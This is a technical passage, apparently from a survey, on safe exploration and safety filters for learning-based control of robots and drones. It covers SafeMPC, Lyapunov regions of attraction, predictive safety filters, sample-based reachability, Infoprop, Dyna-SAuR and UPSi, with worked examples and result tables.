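A plan that stays within the constraints for five steps could still end with the vehicle racing towards a wall. SafeMPC therefore requires the last ellipsoid, R_T, to lie entirely inside a terminal set. This is the safe region from the introduction, where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

After the first action, the algorithm searches for a new plan. If the search fails, the controller carries out the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. For example, a car entering a bend might plan to slow down and move to the centre of the lane. If the algorithm finds no new plan in the next instant, the car slows down as planned.

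The proof works by induction. At the start, the system is in the safe region and the backup controller is a valid plan. Any later plan that passes the check is safe under all plausible dynamics, including the real ones if the GP bound holds. After the system carries out the plan's first action, the remaining actions are still safe. So there is always a safe action, either from a new plan or from the last valid one. Koller and colleagues therefore do not have to prove recursive feasibility, meaning that a new plan exists at every step, which their assumptions are too weak to guarantee.

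### Exploring with a way back

To learn about the dynamics, SafeMPC looks for the most uncertain state and action from which a safe return plan exists. It maximises the sum of the GP's standard deviations over the coordinates of the next state,

σ₁(x₀, u₀) + σ₂(x₀, u₀) + … + σₙ(x₀, u₀).

With one coordinate, this is the same as maximising the entropy of the prediction. With several coordinates, entropy depends on the product of the standard deviations, so the two rules can disagree. For example, standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 have a larger sum than 0.4 and 0.4, but a smaller product.

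Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a physical model that understated the mass and left out friction. The GP started with 25 measurements from the safe region. In the first test, which ran for 300 iterations, the learner could restart from any state it chose. With plans of one step, it could go only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped gaining much information. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit back into the safe region, which made exploration too cautious at first. Four steps worked best, both in this test and in a second one where the learner ran for 200 steps without restarting.

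The 2019 paper adds a second plan that looks further ahead and is optimized only for performance. This plan uses an approximate prediction of uncertainty that takes less computation, and its first action must match that of the safe return plan. In a simulated task, a cart had to move along a rail to a point 0.4 m from the end without letting its pole fall. Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC with a controller that had only the performance plan and enforced the constraints using approximate probabilities. They tested each version in six repetitions of eight runs.

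| Length of performance plan | Failed runs without return plan | Failed runs with SafeMPC | Final cost without return plan | Final cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Five-step plans were too short to avoid crashes. Fifteen-step plans sometimes failed because the solver found no valid plan and the controller had no backup. With a long enough performance plan, SafeMPC prevented all failures, but its cost was about 7% higher. The cost averages leave out failed runs, which makes the controller without a return plan look better than it is.

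These results are encouraging but do not test the full guarantee. Both papers set β to 2 by hand, and the cart's backup controller came from the true dynamics, which a real designer would not know. Even zero failures in 48 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. Calculating the GP's uncertainty along each candidate plan takes most of the computing time, so Koller and colleagues limited the GP to 150 measurements. They expect a carefully optimised version to run in real time.

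### Growing a region that leads back to rest

SafeMPC needs a safe region to return to, and one way to find and enlarge one is with a Lyapunov function, a function v(x) that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate. If every step reduces v throughout the region where v(x) ≤ c, a system that starts there never leaves and eventually comes to rest, and the region is called a region of attraction.

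Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this test to dynamics with a statistical model. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, its value at the next state is at most

v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u).

The policy is safe at x if this upper limit is below v(x). For example, suppose v(x) = x² for states between −1 and 1, so L_v = 2. At x = 0.5, the model predicts that the policy will move the system to 0.3, with βσ = 0.05. The next value of v is at most 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, less than the current value of 0.25.

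A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid and requires a larger decrease to cover the gaps. In the example, v falls by at least 0.06. If the dynamics and the policy both have slopes of at most 1, the theorem allows the nearest grid point to be up to 0.01 away. The interval from −1 to 1 then needs 100 cells, and a system with four state variables needs 100 million at the same spacing. Very close to the resting point, v is too small for the test to succeed, so the method uses an initial policy there that the designer knows to be safe.

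The algorithm alternates between adjusting the policy to make the certified region as large as possible and measuring at informative states and actions from which the next state will provably still be in the region. The earlier method in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) could enlarge the region only for a fixed policy. In an illustrative run of the 2017 algorithm, the region grew to the largest possible safe set within 30 measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used the algorithm to train a neural network policy for a simulated pendulum, which never fell during learning.

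The certificate covers a whole region, so the controller does not have to search for a return plan at every step. But the designer has to find a suitable Lyapunov function, and the grid limits the method to systems with few state variables.

### A filter for any learning algorithm

SafeMPC does the learning and the safety check in a single optimisation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, separate them. Any learning algorithm may propose an action u_L, and a safety filter looks for the closest action from which a safe plan exists. In its simplest form, the filter solves

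minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖ over plans u₀, …, u_{N−1},

subject to four conditions. Every predicted state must satisfy the state constraints, every action must satisfy the action constraints, the plan must stay where the model is confident, and the last state must lie in a terminal set. If the proposed action can start such a plan, it passes through unchanged.

When no full-length plan exists, the filter tries a shorter one that reaches the terminal set by the time the last successful plan would have. If N steps pass without a new full-length plan, the backup controller takes over. The full version uses separate constraint sets for each step ahead to account for the model's errors. Because it avoids regions where the model's predictions are uncertain, it does not need a single worst-case error bound for the whole state space.

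Wabersich and Zeilinger compare the filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver. Keeping a system safe is usually easier than controlling it well, so the filter can leave performance to the learner. It also avoids computing the full safe set in advance, which would take work that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They illustrate the method in simulation on a pendulum that must swing up without overshooting and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables that learns to approach a landing position. The filter can also use a neural network model.

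Koller and colleagues object that a filter with no knowledge of the task can block progress. In their example, a system at position 0 can move by −1, 0 or 1, and negative positions are forbidden. Position −1 would earn a reward of 2, and position 1 a reward of 1. A learner that ignores the constraint proposes −1. The filter replaces this with the closest safe action, 0, so the system never moves, even though moving by 1 would be safe and earn a reward. The objection is weaker for a learner that adapts to the filter, because it could discover that proposing −1 earns nothing and try 1 instead.

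A filter can also fail when a disturbance makes the real system deviate slightly from the model and reach a state from which the filter can find no valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation that allows constraint violations at a penalty. This optimisation always has a solution, and under the paper's assumptions it steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

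### Requiring safety under sampled dynamics

SafeMPC's ellipsoids can be much too large because the method allows for the worst model error separately at every step, even though the real dynamics are a single fixed function. Suppose a command of 1 moves the drone sideways by somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 m, and a command of −1 moves it back by exactly the same distance. After one of each, the drone is back where it started, whatever that distance is. A step-by-step calculation allows for 1.2 m one way and 0.8 m the other, which leaves an error of up to 0.4 m. After ten such pairs, the calculated error is up to 4 m, although the real error is still zero.

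Sampling avoids this problem. The planner draws M complete functions from the GP, simulates the plan under each, and accepts it only if every simulated trajectory is safe. The method in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) recovers the true set of reachable states only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that a finite number is enough.

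Their proof asks how likely a random function is to be close to the true one. Let e^(−φ) be the probability that a function drawn from the GP stays within a tolerance ζ of zero everywhere. If the true function has norm at most B, a draw lands within ζ of it with probability at least e^(−B²/2) times as large. With d unknown coordinates, all of them must be close at once, which happens with probability at least

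q = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)).

All M independent draws miss with probability at most (1 − q)^M. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for samples drawn before any data arrive. For d = 2, φ = 1.5, δ = 0.01 and B = 1, the exponent is −4 and q is 0.018, so about 250 samples are enough. With B = 3, the exponent is −12 and the planner needs about 750,000.

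| Unknown coordinates d | Norm limit B | φ | Samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 250 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 750,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 7 trillion |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 billion |
| 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 120 billion |

Even φ = 1.5 corresponds to a loose tolerance. At that value, a random function has a 22% chance of staying within ζ of zero, which requires ζ to be at least 0.28 prior standard deviations. A tighter tolerance raises φ, and the number of samples grows exponentially with φ. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt on functions with a norm of 10, for which the bound would be above 10⁴⁵.

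Vignola and colleagues call the bound a conservative worst case and find that far fewer samples keep their policies safe in practice. With that few samples the theorem no longer applies, so the evidence for safety comes from the experiments. The theorem does have an advantage over the bounds from sampled functions in the previous section, because it assumes only that the true function's norm is at most B, not that the function comes from the same distribution as the samples. But the designer again has to supply B, which nobody knows how to derive from a real machine.

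Since the best sample may still be wrong by ζ, the planner also has to leave some room around each simulated trajectory. After k steps, the required distance is proportional to

(ζ + w)(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)),

where w is the largest possible disturbance and L limits how fast the dynamics magnify differences. With L = 1.3, no disturbance and ζ = 0.01 m, it is 0.09 m after five steps, a tenth of the error in the example at the start of this section. Errors still compound, but they start from a much smaller value.

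As the system runs, the planner discards samples whose predictions differ too much from what actually happened. The limit is wide enough that the sample close to the true dynamics is always kept. Discarding samples makes later plans less cautious and lets Prajapat and colleagues prove recursive feasibility, which means that if a plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ one exists at every later step. The proof also requires a terminal set that works for all the sampled functions. In their simulated car example, they calculated reachable sets with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples.

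### Exploring without returning to the start

Many methods for safe exploration assume that the learner can return to a chosen starting state after each experiment. A drone in flight cannot do this, and it does not know its dynamics well enough to steer exactly to the state where a measurement would be most useful. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can still explore systematically under these conditions.

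Their planner looks for a policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics and passes through a very uncertain state under at least one of them. If the real system follows the predicted path closely, it makes an informative measurement at or near that state. If it drifts away, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the data from the drift give some information about the error.

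For this argument to work, the planner must aim for states with more uncertainty than it strictly needs. To guarantee a measurement where the width of the confidence interval is at least ε_c, it must plan for a width of

ε_d = ε_c + L_w(ε_c + w) Σ (L + L_w)^k, summed over k from 0 to H − 1,

where H is the number of steps and L_w limits how fast the width changes from place to place. With L = 1.1, L_w = 0.2, ε_c = 0.01 and no noise, the planner must aim for a width of 0.095 in a ten-step plan and 1.27 in a twenty-step plan. For long plans, exploration may therefore stop while the model is still quite uncertain.

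The main theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system stays safe at all times and that exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then, the learner can certify every policy that is truly safe by a chosen margin and connected to the initial safe policies by a continuous path of safe policies. It may never find a safe policy that it could reach only by trying unsafe ones. The theorem assumes known bounds on the norm, slopes and noise, and a safe region in which the controller can steer from any state to any other within a fixed time.

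Learning all the dynamics that are safe to explore wastes time if the machine has a specific task. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward possible under any plausible dynamics with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. While exploring, it always keeps a safe way back to the safe region but usually replans without going back.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. They compared SageDynX with a controller that gathered no new data and with one that explored for 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before starting the task. SageDynX's total shortfall relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth of either alternative's. For the car, planning one control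 sequence took 32 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time use. SageDynX is this fast because it checks a finite number of sampled functions instead of all plausible dynamics.

### Learning dynamics that are partly random

The methods above treat randomness as a bounded disturbance or leave it out. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli try to learn this randomness in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025). They consider systems such as a drone in turbulent air, where the same control leads to a different trajectory each time. For each control θ and time t, they estimate the probability distribution of the state and use it to estimate the probability that the state is safe.

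The learner runs a chosen control several times and estimates the distribution from the resulting trajectories. A kernel method then extends the estimates to other controls and times, with confidence bounds like those of a GP. Next, the learner picks the most uncertain control and time, but only from controls under which the system is safe with probability at least 1 − ε at every moment and, with probability at least 1 − ξ, ends in a region from which it can restart. Unlike SageDynX, the method therefore needs resets.

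The safety test is the weaker kind, which limits the risk at each moment separately. With ε = 0.1, a system that spent a different tenth of each run outside the limits would pass, even though every run violated the constraint.

The guarantee requires a known safe control, a known control that allows a restart, sufficiently smooth dynamics, and limits on the norms of the safety and reset functions. For very smooth dynamics, the number of rounds grows no faster than 1/η³, where η is the uncertainty at which exploration stops. But the number of trajectories per control must grow as the cube of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 1,000 rounds would require a billion trajectories per control.

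Brogat-Motte and colleagues ran their experiment for 1,000 rounds and estimated each probability from 200 simulated trajectories. The system moved in a square with strong random disturbances around one point and had to return to a disk at the centre. Looser limits on ε and ξ let the learner try a wider range of controls, and the strictest limits kept it close to the initial control. The simulation also clipped the controls to help keep the system inside the square, so the results do not show how safe the learning rule would be by itself. A full run took less than 32 minutes on standard hardware.

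Over 1,000 random controls, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 with ε = ξ = 0.1, compared with 0.002 without safety limits. Always predicting 50% would have done better, with an error of at most 0.25. The error is probably so high because the kernel estimate falls to zero far from the data, so the model predicts that unexplored controls are unsafe even when they are safe. These predictions err on the side of caution, but they leave a learner with strict limits knowing very little about most of the controls it could have used.

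## Entropy thresholds for neural network models

Most of the planners described so far use GPs, which become impractical as data accumulate. An exact GP needs the matrix K, which has a row and a column for each measurement. Koller and colleagues limited theirs to 150 measurements to save computing time. With 4,000,000 measurements, the number that one method below needed for a simulated walking robot, K would have 16 trillion entries and take up about 128 terabytes. Approximate GPs use smaller matrices but lose some accuracy. Smooth kernels also model the dynamics of legged robots poorly, because the forces change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

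A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so its prediction time doesn't depend on the amount of training data. But an ordinary network tends to overfit when data are scarce, and its output doesn't show where its predictions are poor. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends probabilistic ensembles, which also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

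### How disagreement measures ignorance

A probabilistic ensemble is a group of neural networks, often five or seven, that all learn the same dynamics. For each coordinate of the next state, every network predicts a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of

½ ln v + (x' − μ)²/(2v)

over the data, where x' is the value that actually followed. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density. A network cannot do well by always predicting a small variance, because the second term becomes very large whenever the mean is off. The best choice of v is the average squared error, so v comes to reflect the noise in the system.

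Each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of the data. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions usually differ elsewhere because the data do not constrain them enough. The spread of their predicted means therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, while their predicted variances estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

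Suppose four networks predict how far the drone will move in the next second. In a familiar part of the room, they predict mean distances of 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 m, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The variance of the four means is 0.01. In a part of the room the drone has never visited, they predict mean distances of 0.4, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6 m with the same noise variance, and the variance of the means is 0.36.

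This estimate has weaker theoretical support than a GP's standard deviation. Theorems give conditions under which a GP's confidence bounds contain the true function, but no comparable theorem ensures that an ensemble's members disagree wherever they are wrong, and they sometimes make the same error.

### How a policy exploits its model

Reinforcement learning can take millions of trials, and most machines would break before completing that many. Dyna-style methods, named after a 1991 algorithm by Richard Sutton, do most of the training in simulation. They fit a model to some real data, improve the policy on simulated trajectories from that model, use the policy to collect more real data, and repeat.

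The policy that scores best in simulation often does so partly because of errors in the model. Suppose a learner compares 1,000 policies that would each earn a reward of 10 on the real machine, and the model's estimate for each has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best policy will appear to earn about 13.2, because the learner has selected the one with the largest overestimate. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it is especially dangerous when the errors concern safety. If the model wrongly predicts that a falling drone recovers by itself in one corner of the room, a policy optimised in that model may learn to dive there.

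Let C be the most by which the simulated reward can exceed the real one. If ε is the worst mismatch between the modelled and the real dynamics anywhere the simulation goes, C is proportional to

ε(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + (T + 1)γᵀ),

where T is the length of the simulated trajectories and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ close to 1, C grows roughly with the square of T. Earlier algorithms kept C small by keeping T small. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), published by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019, typically simulates only a few steps at a time. But a policy trained on short trajectories may miss consequences that take longer to appear. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) introduced an algorithm called MACURA, which reduces ε instead by using the model only where the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is low.

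### Infoprop and the certain set

Simulations with an ensemble usually use trajectory sampling, which picks a network at random at each step and draws the next state from its prediction. This treats disagreement between the networks as if it were noise in the system. In the unfamiliar part of the room, each step would add a variance of 0.40 to the drone's simulated position, although noise accounts for only 0.04. After 25 such steps, the standard deviation would be 3.2 m, compared with 1 m from noise alone.

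Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Infoprop that removes this extra spread and measures the ignorance behind it. For one coordinate, each simulated step works as follows:

1. Infoprop combines the networks' predictions into one Gaussian. Its variance v is the harmonic mean of the networks' variances, and its mean μ gives more weight to networks that predict less noise.
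2. It computes the disagreement d, the variance of the networks' means around μ.
3. It draws a provisional next state x̂ by trajectory sampling.
4. It computes K = v/(v + d) and draws the simulated next state from a Gaussian with mean μ + K(x̂ − μ) and variance r = (1 − K)v.

In the familiar part of the room, K is 0.8. A provisional state of 1.3 m leads to a Gaussian with mean 1.24 and variance 0.008. In the unfamiliar part, K is 0.1, so the same provisional state leads to a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.036. In both cases the simulated states have the right overall spread, because

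K²(v + d) + (1 − K)v = Kv + (1 − K)v = v.

The variance r describes how unsure the learner should still be about what the real system would have done, given the provisional state from the model. If the networks agree perfectly, r is zero. Infoprop expresses r as an entropy in bits,

H = ½ log₂(2πe r) − log₂ Δ,

where Δ is the resolution at which the state is measured. With Δ = 1 cm, H is 5.2 bits in the familiar part of the room and 6.3 bits in the unfamiliar part.

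The certain set contains the states and actions for which this entropy is below a threshold:

E = { (x, u) : H(x, u) ≤ λ₁ }.

Infoprop stops a simulated trajectory when it leaves the certain set or when the entropies along it add up to more than a second threshold, λ₂. The second condition is needed because small errors can accumulate even when each prediction is good. Stopping matters because Infoprop removes the ensemble's disagreement from the simulated states. Inside the certain set, the trajectories spread as they would if the model were correct, so the data used to train the policy contain no other sign that the model may be wrong. The method assumes that, within the certain set, the ensemble does not underestimate the noise and its predictions are right on average.

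Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on simulated robots. On a one-legged hopper, Infoprop's simulated trajectories stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps after 120,000 real interactions. MBPO used 11 steps at that stage, and MACURA at most 10. Policies trained with Infoprop performed at least as well as MACURA's on several robots, but learning became unstable on a humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues also report that a small physical unicycle robot using Infoprop learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional model predictive controller.

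### A filter trained to avoid failure and ignorance

Infoprop protects a policy from bad simulated data but does not stop it from crashing the real machine. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use the certain set to train a safety filter. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data. Unlike SafeMPC, it does not need a physical model or a backup controller. It repeats three steps:

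1. It fits an ensemble to all the data so far, which determines the current certain set.
2. It trains a filter in simulation to keep the system away from failures and inside the certain set.
3. It trains a control policy behind this filter, in simulation and in 40,000 interactions with the real system, and adds the real data to the collection.

The new data usually reduce disagreement near the states the policy has visited, so the certain set grows and the next filter can permit more.

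In each state, the filter permits the actions on one side of a flat boundary, those with wᵀu ≥ b. If the policy proposes an action on the other side, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The filter network outputs a vector q with a length between 0 and 1, from which the algorithm computes

w = q/‖q‖ and b = (2‖q‖ − 1)‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The direction of q determines which actions the filter favours, and its length determines how many it forbids. For a cart driven by a single force between −1 and 1, q = 0.3 permits every force from −0.4 upwards, and q = −0.9 permits only forces of −0.8 or below. An earlier method had the network output w and b directly. That makes the search much harder, because many pairs describe the same boundary and others miss the range of possible actions altogether. When Eisele and colleagues tried it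 in Dyna-SAuR, the filter was unreliable.

The filter learns from a simple reward:

r = 1 if the state is safe and (x, u) is in the certain set, and r = −1/(1 − γ) otherwise.

The simulated trajectory ends after the penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100, and a trajectory that never fails has a total discounted reward of 100. If it fails after T steps, the total is (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is −81 for T = 10, about 0 for T = 69 and 27 for T = 100. Delaying a failure always increases the total, but failures more than a few hundred steps away hardly affect it.

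Leaving the certain set carries the same penalty as a crash. Without this penalty, the filter could learn to respond to an impending crash by steering into a region where the model wrongly predicts a recovery. It also makes the filter block unfamiliar actions that would have been harmless.

A filter that forbade nearly every action might score well on this reward, so training also subtracts a small multiple of ‖q‖. Without that term, the filters on the cart task still worked but hindered the control policy. Many of the simulated trajectories start shortly before an earlier failure, when the right action can still prevent it. About half the trajectories use actions from the current control policy with added noise. The rest use random actions, because the filter must also work with future policies.

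The control policy is penalized for the distance between the action it proposes and the one the filter lets through. This gives the policy an incentive to find actions that the filter accepts, which partly addresses Koller and colleagues' objection that a learner can get stuck proposing a forbidden action.

### How many failures remained

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to position 4.1 on a track ending at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt more than 24 degrees. In the second, Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors, had to walk while keeping its height and torso tilt within limits. Walker must plan ahead, because once it has jumped too hard, no action can keep it below the height limit.

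On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run, and each run included at least five rounds of 40,000 interactions, equivalent to about 400 full-length episodes in total. Eisele and colleagues report that on both tasks Dyna-SAuR reduced failures by a factor of at least 100 compared with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the expected number of failures; DH-RL, which learns a filter by trial and error in the environment; and Infoprop without a filter. For Walker, the paper plots the accumulated failures on a logarithmic scale but does not state the totals.

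Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the other safe methods on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop without a filter earned more than any of the safe methods on both tasks.

The failure counts leave out the initial data. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 interactions from a controller that balanced the pole. For Walker, it started with 4,000,000 interactions from a partly trained walking policy, equal to 100 rounds of its own data collection. Eisele and colleagues added noise to these controllers' actions and replaced every second action with a random one. They needed this variety because the filter allows every action on one side of its boundary, so the model has to be accurate for many different actions in each state. Covering those actions takes far more data with Walker's six motors than with the cart's one.

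The other learning methods received the same number of interactions before the count began, so the comparison between them is fair. But the initial data collection had no safeguards. At 100 actions per second, 4,000,000 interactions would take about eleven hours, with a random action at every other step. An engineer with a good simulator or records from many similar machines could obtain such data. For a new machine, collecting them could be the most dangerous part. The data do not have to contain a solution to the task, however, since Walker learned a walking gait that was absent from its initial data.

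Dyna-SAuR uses entropy only to forbid actions. Its policy explores by adding random noise to its actions, so the certain set grows wherever the policy happens to go. On the cart task, the set spread from the starting area to the distant goal. On Walker, it grew less, and performance stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues suggest choosing informative actions deliberately, as the GP methods do. Dyna-SAuR also has no formal guarantee, because its filter comes from a finite number of simulated trajectories.

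### Certainty as a constraint on planning

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, bring an ensemble into the predictive safety filter, which looks for a safe plan close to the learner's proposed action. Their method, UPSi, measures certainty as the share of the total variance that is due to noise:

K = v/(v + d).

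The share is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8 in the familiar part of the drone's room and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.1 in the unfamiliar part. UPSi averages this share over all coordinates of the state and counts a state and action as certain if the average is at least ξ.

Infoprop also uses K to correct its simulated states, but a threshold on K behaves differently from a threshold on Infoprop's entropy. If the prediction is treated as Gaussian, the mutual information from the introduction is ½ ln(1/K), so for one coordinate a lower limit on K sets an upper limit on how much the learner could still learn. Infoprop's entropy depends on r = vd/(v + d), which stays the same when noise and disagreement are swapped. The table includes the fan and the unvisited corner from the introduction, with disagreement representing ignorance and all variances in square metres for simplicity.

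| | Noise variance | Disagreement | Infoprop entropy (bits) | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar part of the room | 0.04 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar part of the room | 0.04 | 0.36 | 6.3 | 0.10 |
| Above the fan | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.99 |
| Unvisited corner | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.4 | 0.01 |

An entropy threshold of 5.5 bits would admit the corner, where the networks disagree by about a metre. Entropy is a good guide to ignorance when noise is similar everywhere, as in the first two rows, but it can miss ignorance where the networks predict very little noise. The share due to noise identifies the corner correctly. However, because this measure is relative, it can be high in a very noisy place despite a large disagreement, and even a tiny disagreement makes it low in a nearly noise-free system.

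Averaging over coordinates can also hide one that the model predicts badly. With four coordinates, three perfect predictions and one pure guess average 0.75, which would pass the threshold of 0.7 that Frauenknecht and colleagues used for a cart with a pole. Infoprop avoids this by applying a separate threshold to each coordinate.

UPSi predicts a sequence of ellipsoids around a planned path, much as SafeMPC does. It adds a certainty constraint to the filter's usual conditions, which requires every state in the ellipsoids, together with its planned action, to be in the certain set.

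The main theorem states that the ellipsoids contain every trajectory the real system could follow, provided that the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change. Inside the certain set, the ensemble must also not underestimate the noise, and its average prediction must be unbiased. The theorem depends heavily on this last assumption because the ellipsoids allow for noise but not for disagreement between the networks. With ξ = 0.9 and a single coordinate, UPSi's ellipsoids can leave out disagreement with a standard deviation up to a third that of the noise. If all the networks make the same mistake, K is close to 1 and the plan passes the certainty constraint, even though the theorem no longer applies.

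### What the tested version left out

In a first test, on a cart with a pole, the ellipsoids contained all of 100,000 simulated trajectories. Frauenknecht and colleagues knew the noise bound and the other constants there. For the learning experiments they simplified UPSi in several ways, which break the formal guarantees:

- The ellipsoids leave out the extra room for approximation errors.
- Only the planned path has to stay in the certain set, not the ellipsoids around it.
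- The plan includes no feedback to correct deviations.
- The constraints are soft, so a plan can violate them at a high cost.
- If the filter finds no plan and has used up its last valid one, the learner's action goes through unchanged.

They ran this version on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a drone with 12 state variables that had to climb half a metre without rolling or pitching more than 10 degrees. It earned about as much reward as MBPO without a filter. It violated the constraints less often than XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty constraint. The difference was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. The table gives results from these experiments, with ranges over eight runs.

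| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed after training, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Time to find a plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.1 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC but failed to find a plan less often. Many of its corrections may have been small, since it always looks for the closest acceptable action. Planning currently takes too long for use on a real drone, which needs a new command many times a second. The results support adding a certainty constraint, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint alone, because UPSi and XMPSC also differ in how they predict future states and solve the planning problem.

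### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too loose lets the policy or planner into regions where the model is wrong, which makes model exploitation more likely. A loose threshold is a high λ₁ for Infoprop's entropy and a low ξ for UPSi's share due to noise. If the threshold is too strict, few useful plans fit inside the certain set. The learner collects real data only where the filter allows, so it may never gather the data that would enlarge the set.

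After each round of training, Infoprop sets its thresholds from the entropy of the model's predictions at all the real training data points. λ₁ is the 99th percentile of these entropies, calculated separately for each coordinate. λ₂ is 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 0.5 bits, a trajectory may accumulate 50 bits, enough for 100 of the model's most precise predictions or 50 predictions at 1 bit each.

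This rule needs little tuning and adapts to each robot, and Dyna-SAuR uses the same percentages when it trains its control policy. But the threshold is set relative to the model's own performance, so a poor model with high entropy everywhere gets a high threshold, and about 99% of its training data still count as certain in each coordinate. The threshold also changes with every retraining, so a state and action in the certain set are not guaranteed to stay there. UPSi's theory simply assumes that the set never shrinks.

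Stricter thresholds can cause problems unrelated to safety. On the hopper, lowering the percentage for λ₁ from 99% to 97% gave the most accurate simulated data but made learning unstable, while raising it to 99.99% made learning more stable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the algorithm that estimates future rewards overfits to very consistent data. Layer normalisation, a standard change to the networks, made learning stable even at 97%.

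For UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues recommend values of ξ close to 1. They chose their settings by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best, which gave ξ = 0.9 for the pendulum and the drone and 0.7 for the cart. This is harmless in simulation, but on a real machine a bad value can cause a crash, the same problem as with tuning β by trial and error. A GP's β at least corresponds to a stated probability of error when its assumptions hold, whereas λ₁ and ξ have no such interpretation.

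Eisele and colleagues tested whether their threshold separated good predictions from bad ones. They took the models from the first five rounds of one run on the cart task and compared each model's predictions with the simulator at about 420,000 state-action combinations. Every combination in the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01, and the region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the certain set, so the threshold was cautious in this case. The test covered two slices of a four-dimensional state space, and the paper reports no equivalent for Walker. The test also required the true dynamics at states the learner had not visited, which an engineer with a real machine could measure only by visiting those states.

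## Trading exploration against reward and constraints

Dyna-SAuR, the learned filter from the previous section, gathers data wherever random noise takes its policy. Choosing informative actions deliberately is more efficient, but it brings three goals into conflict. The learner should earn reward by doing its task, explore to gather the data it needs to find a better policy, and enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, because the best one may lie outside that set at first. A drone that flies the same safe circuit every day earns a steady reward but learns almost nothing. If it visits every unfamiliar corner instead, it learns more but neglects its task. In either case, it may stay near its safe seed if its data never help to certify anything new. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes this as a dilemma between exploration, exploitation and expansion.

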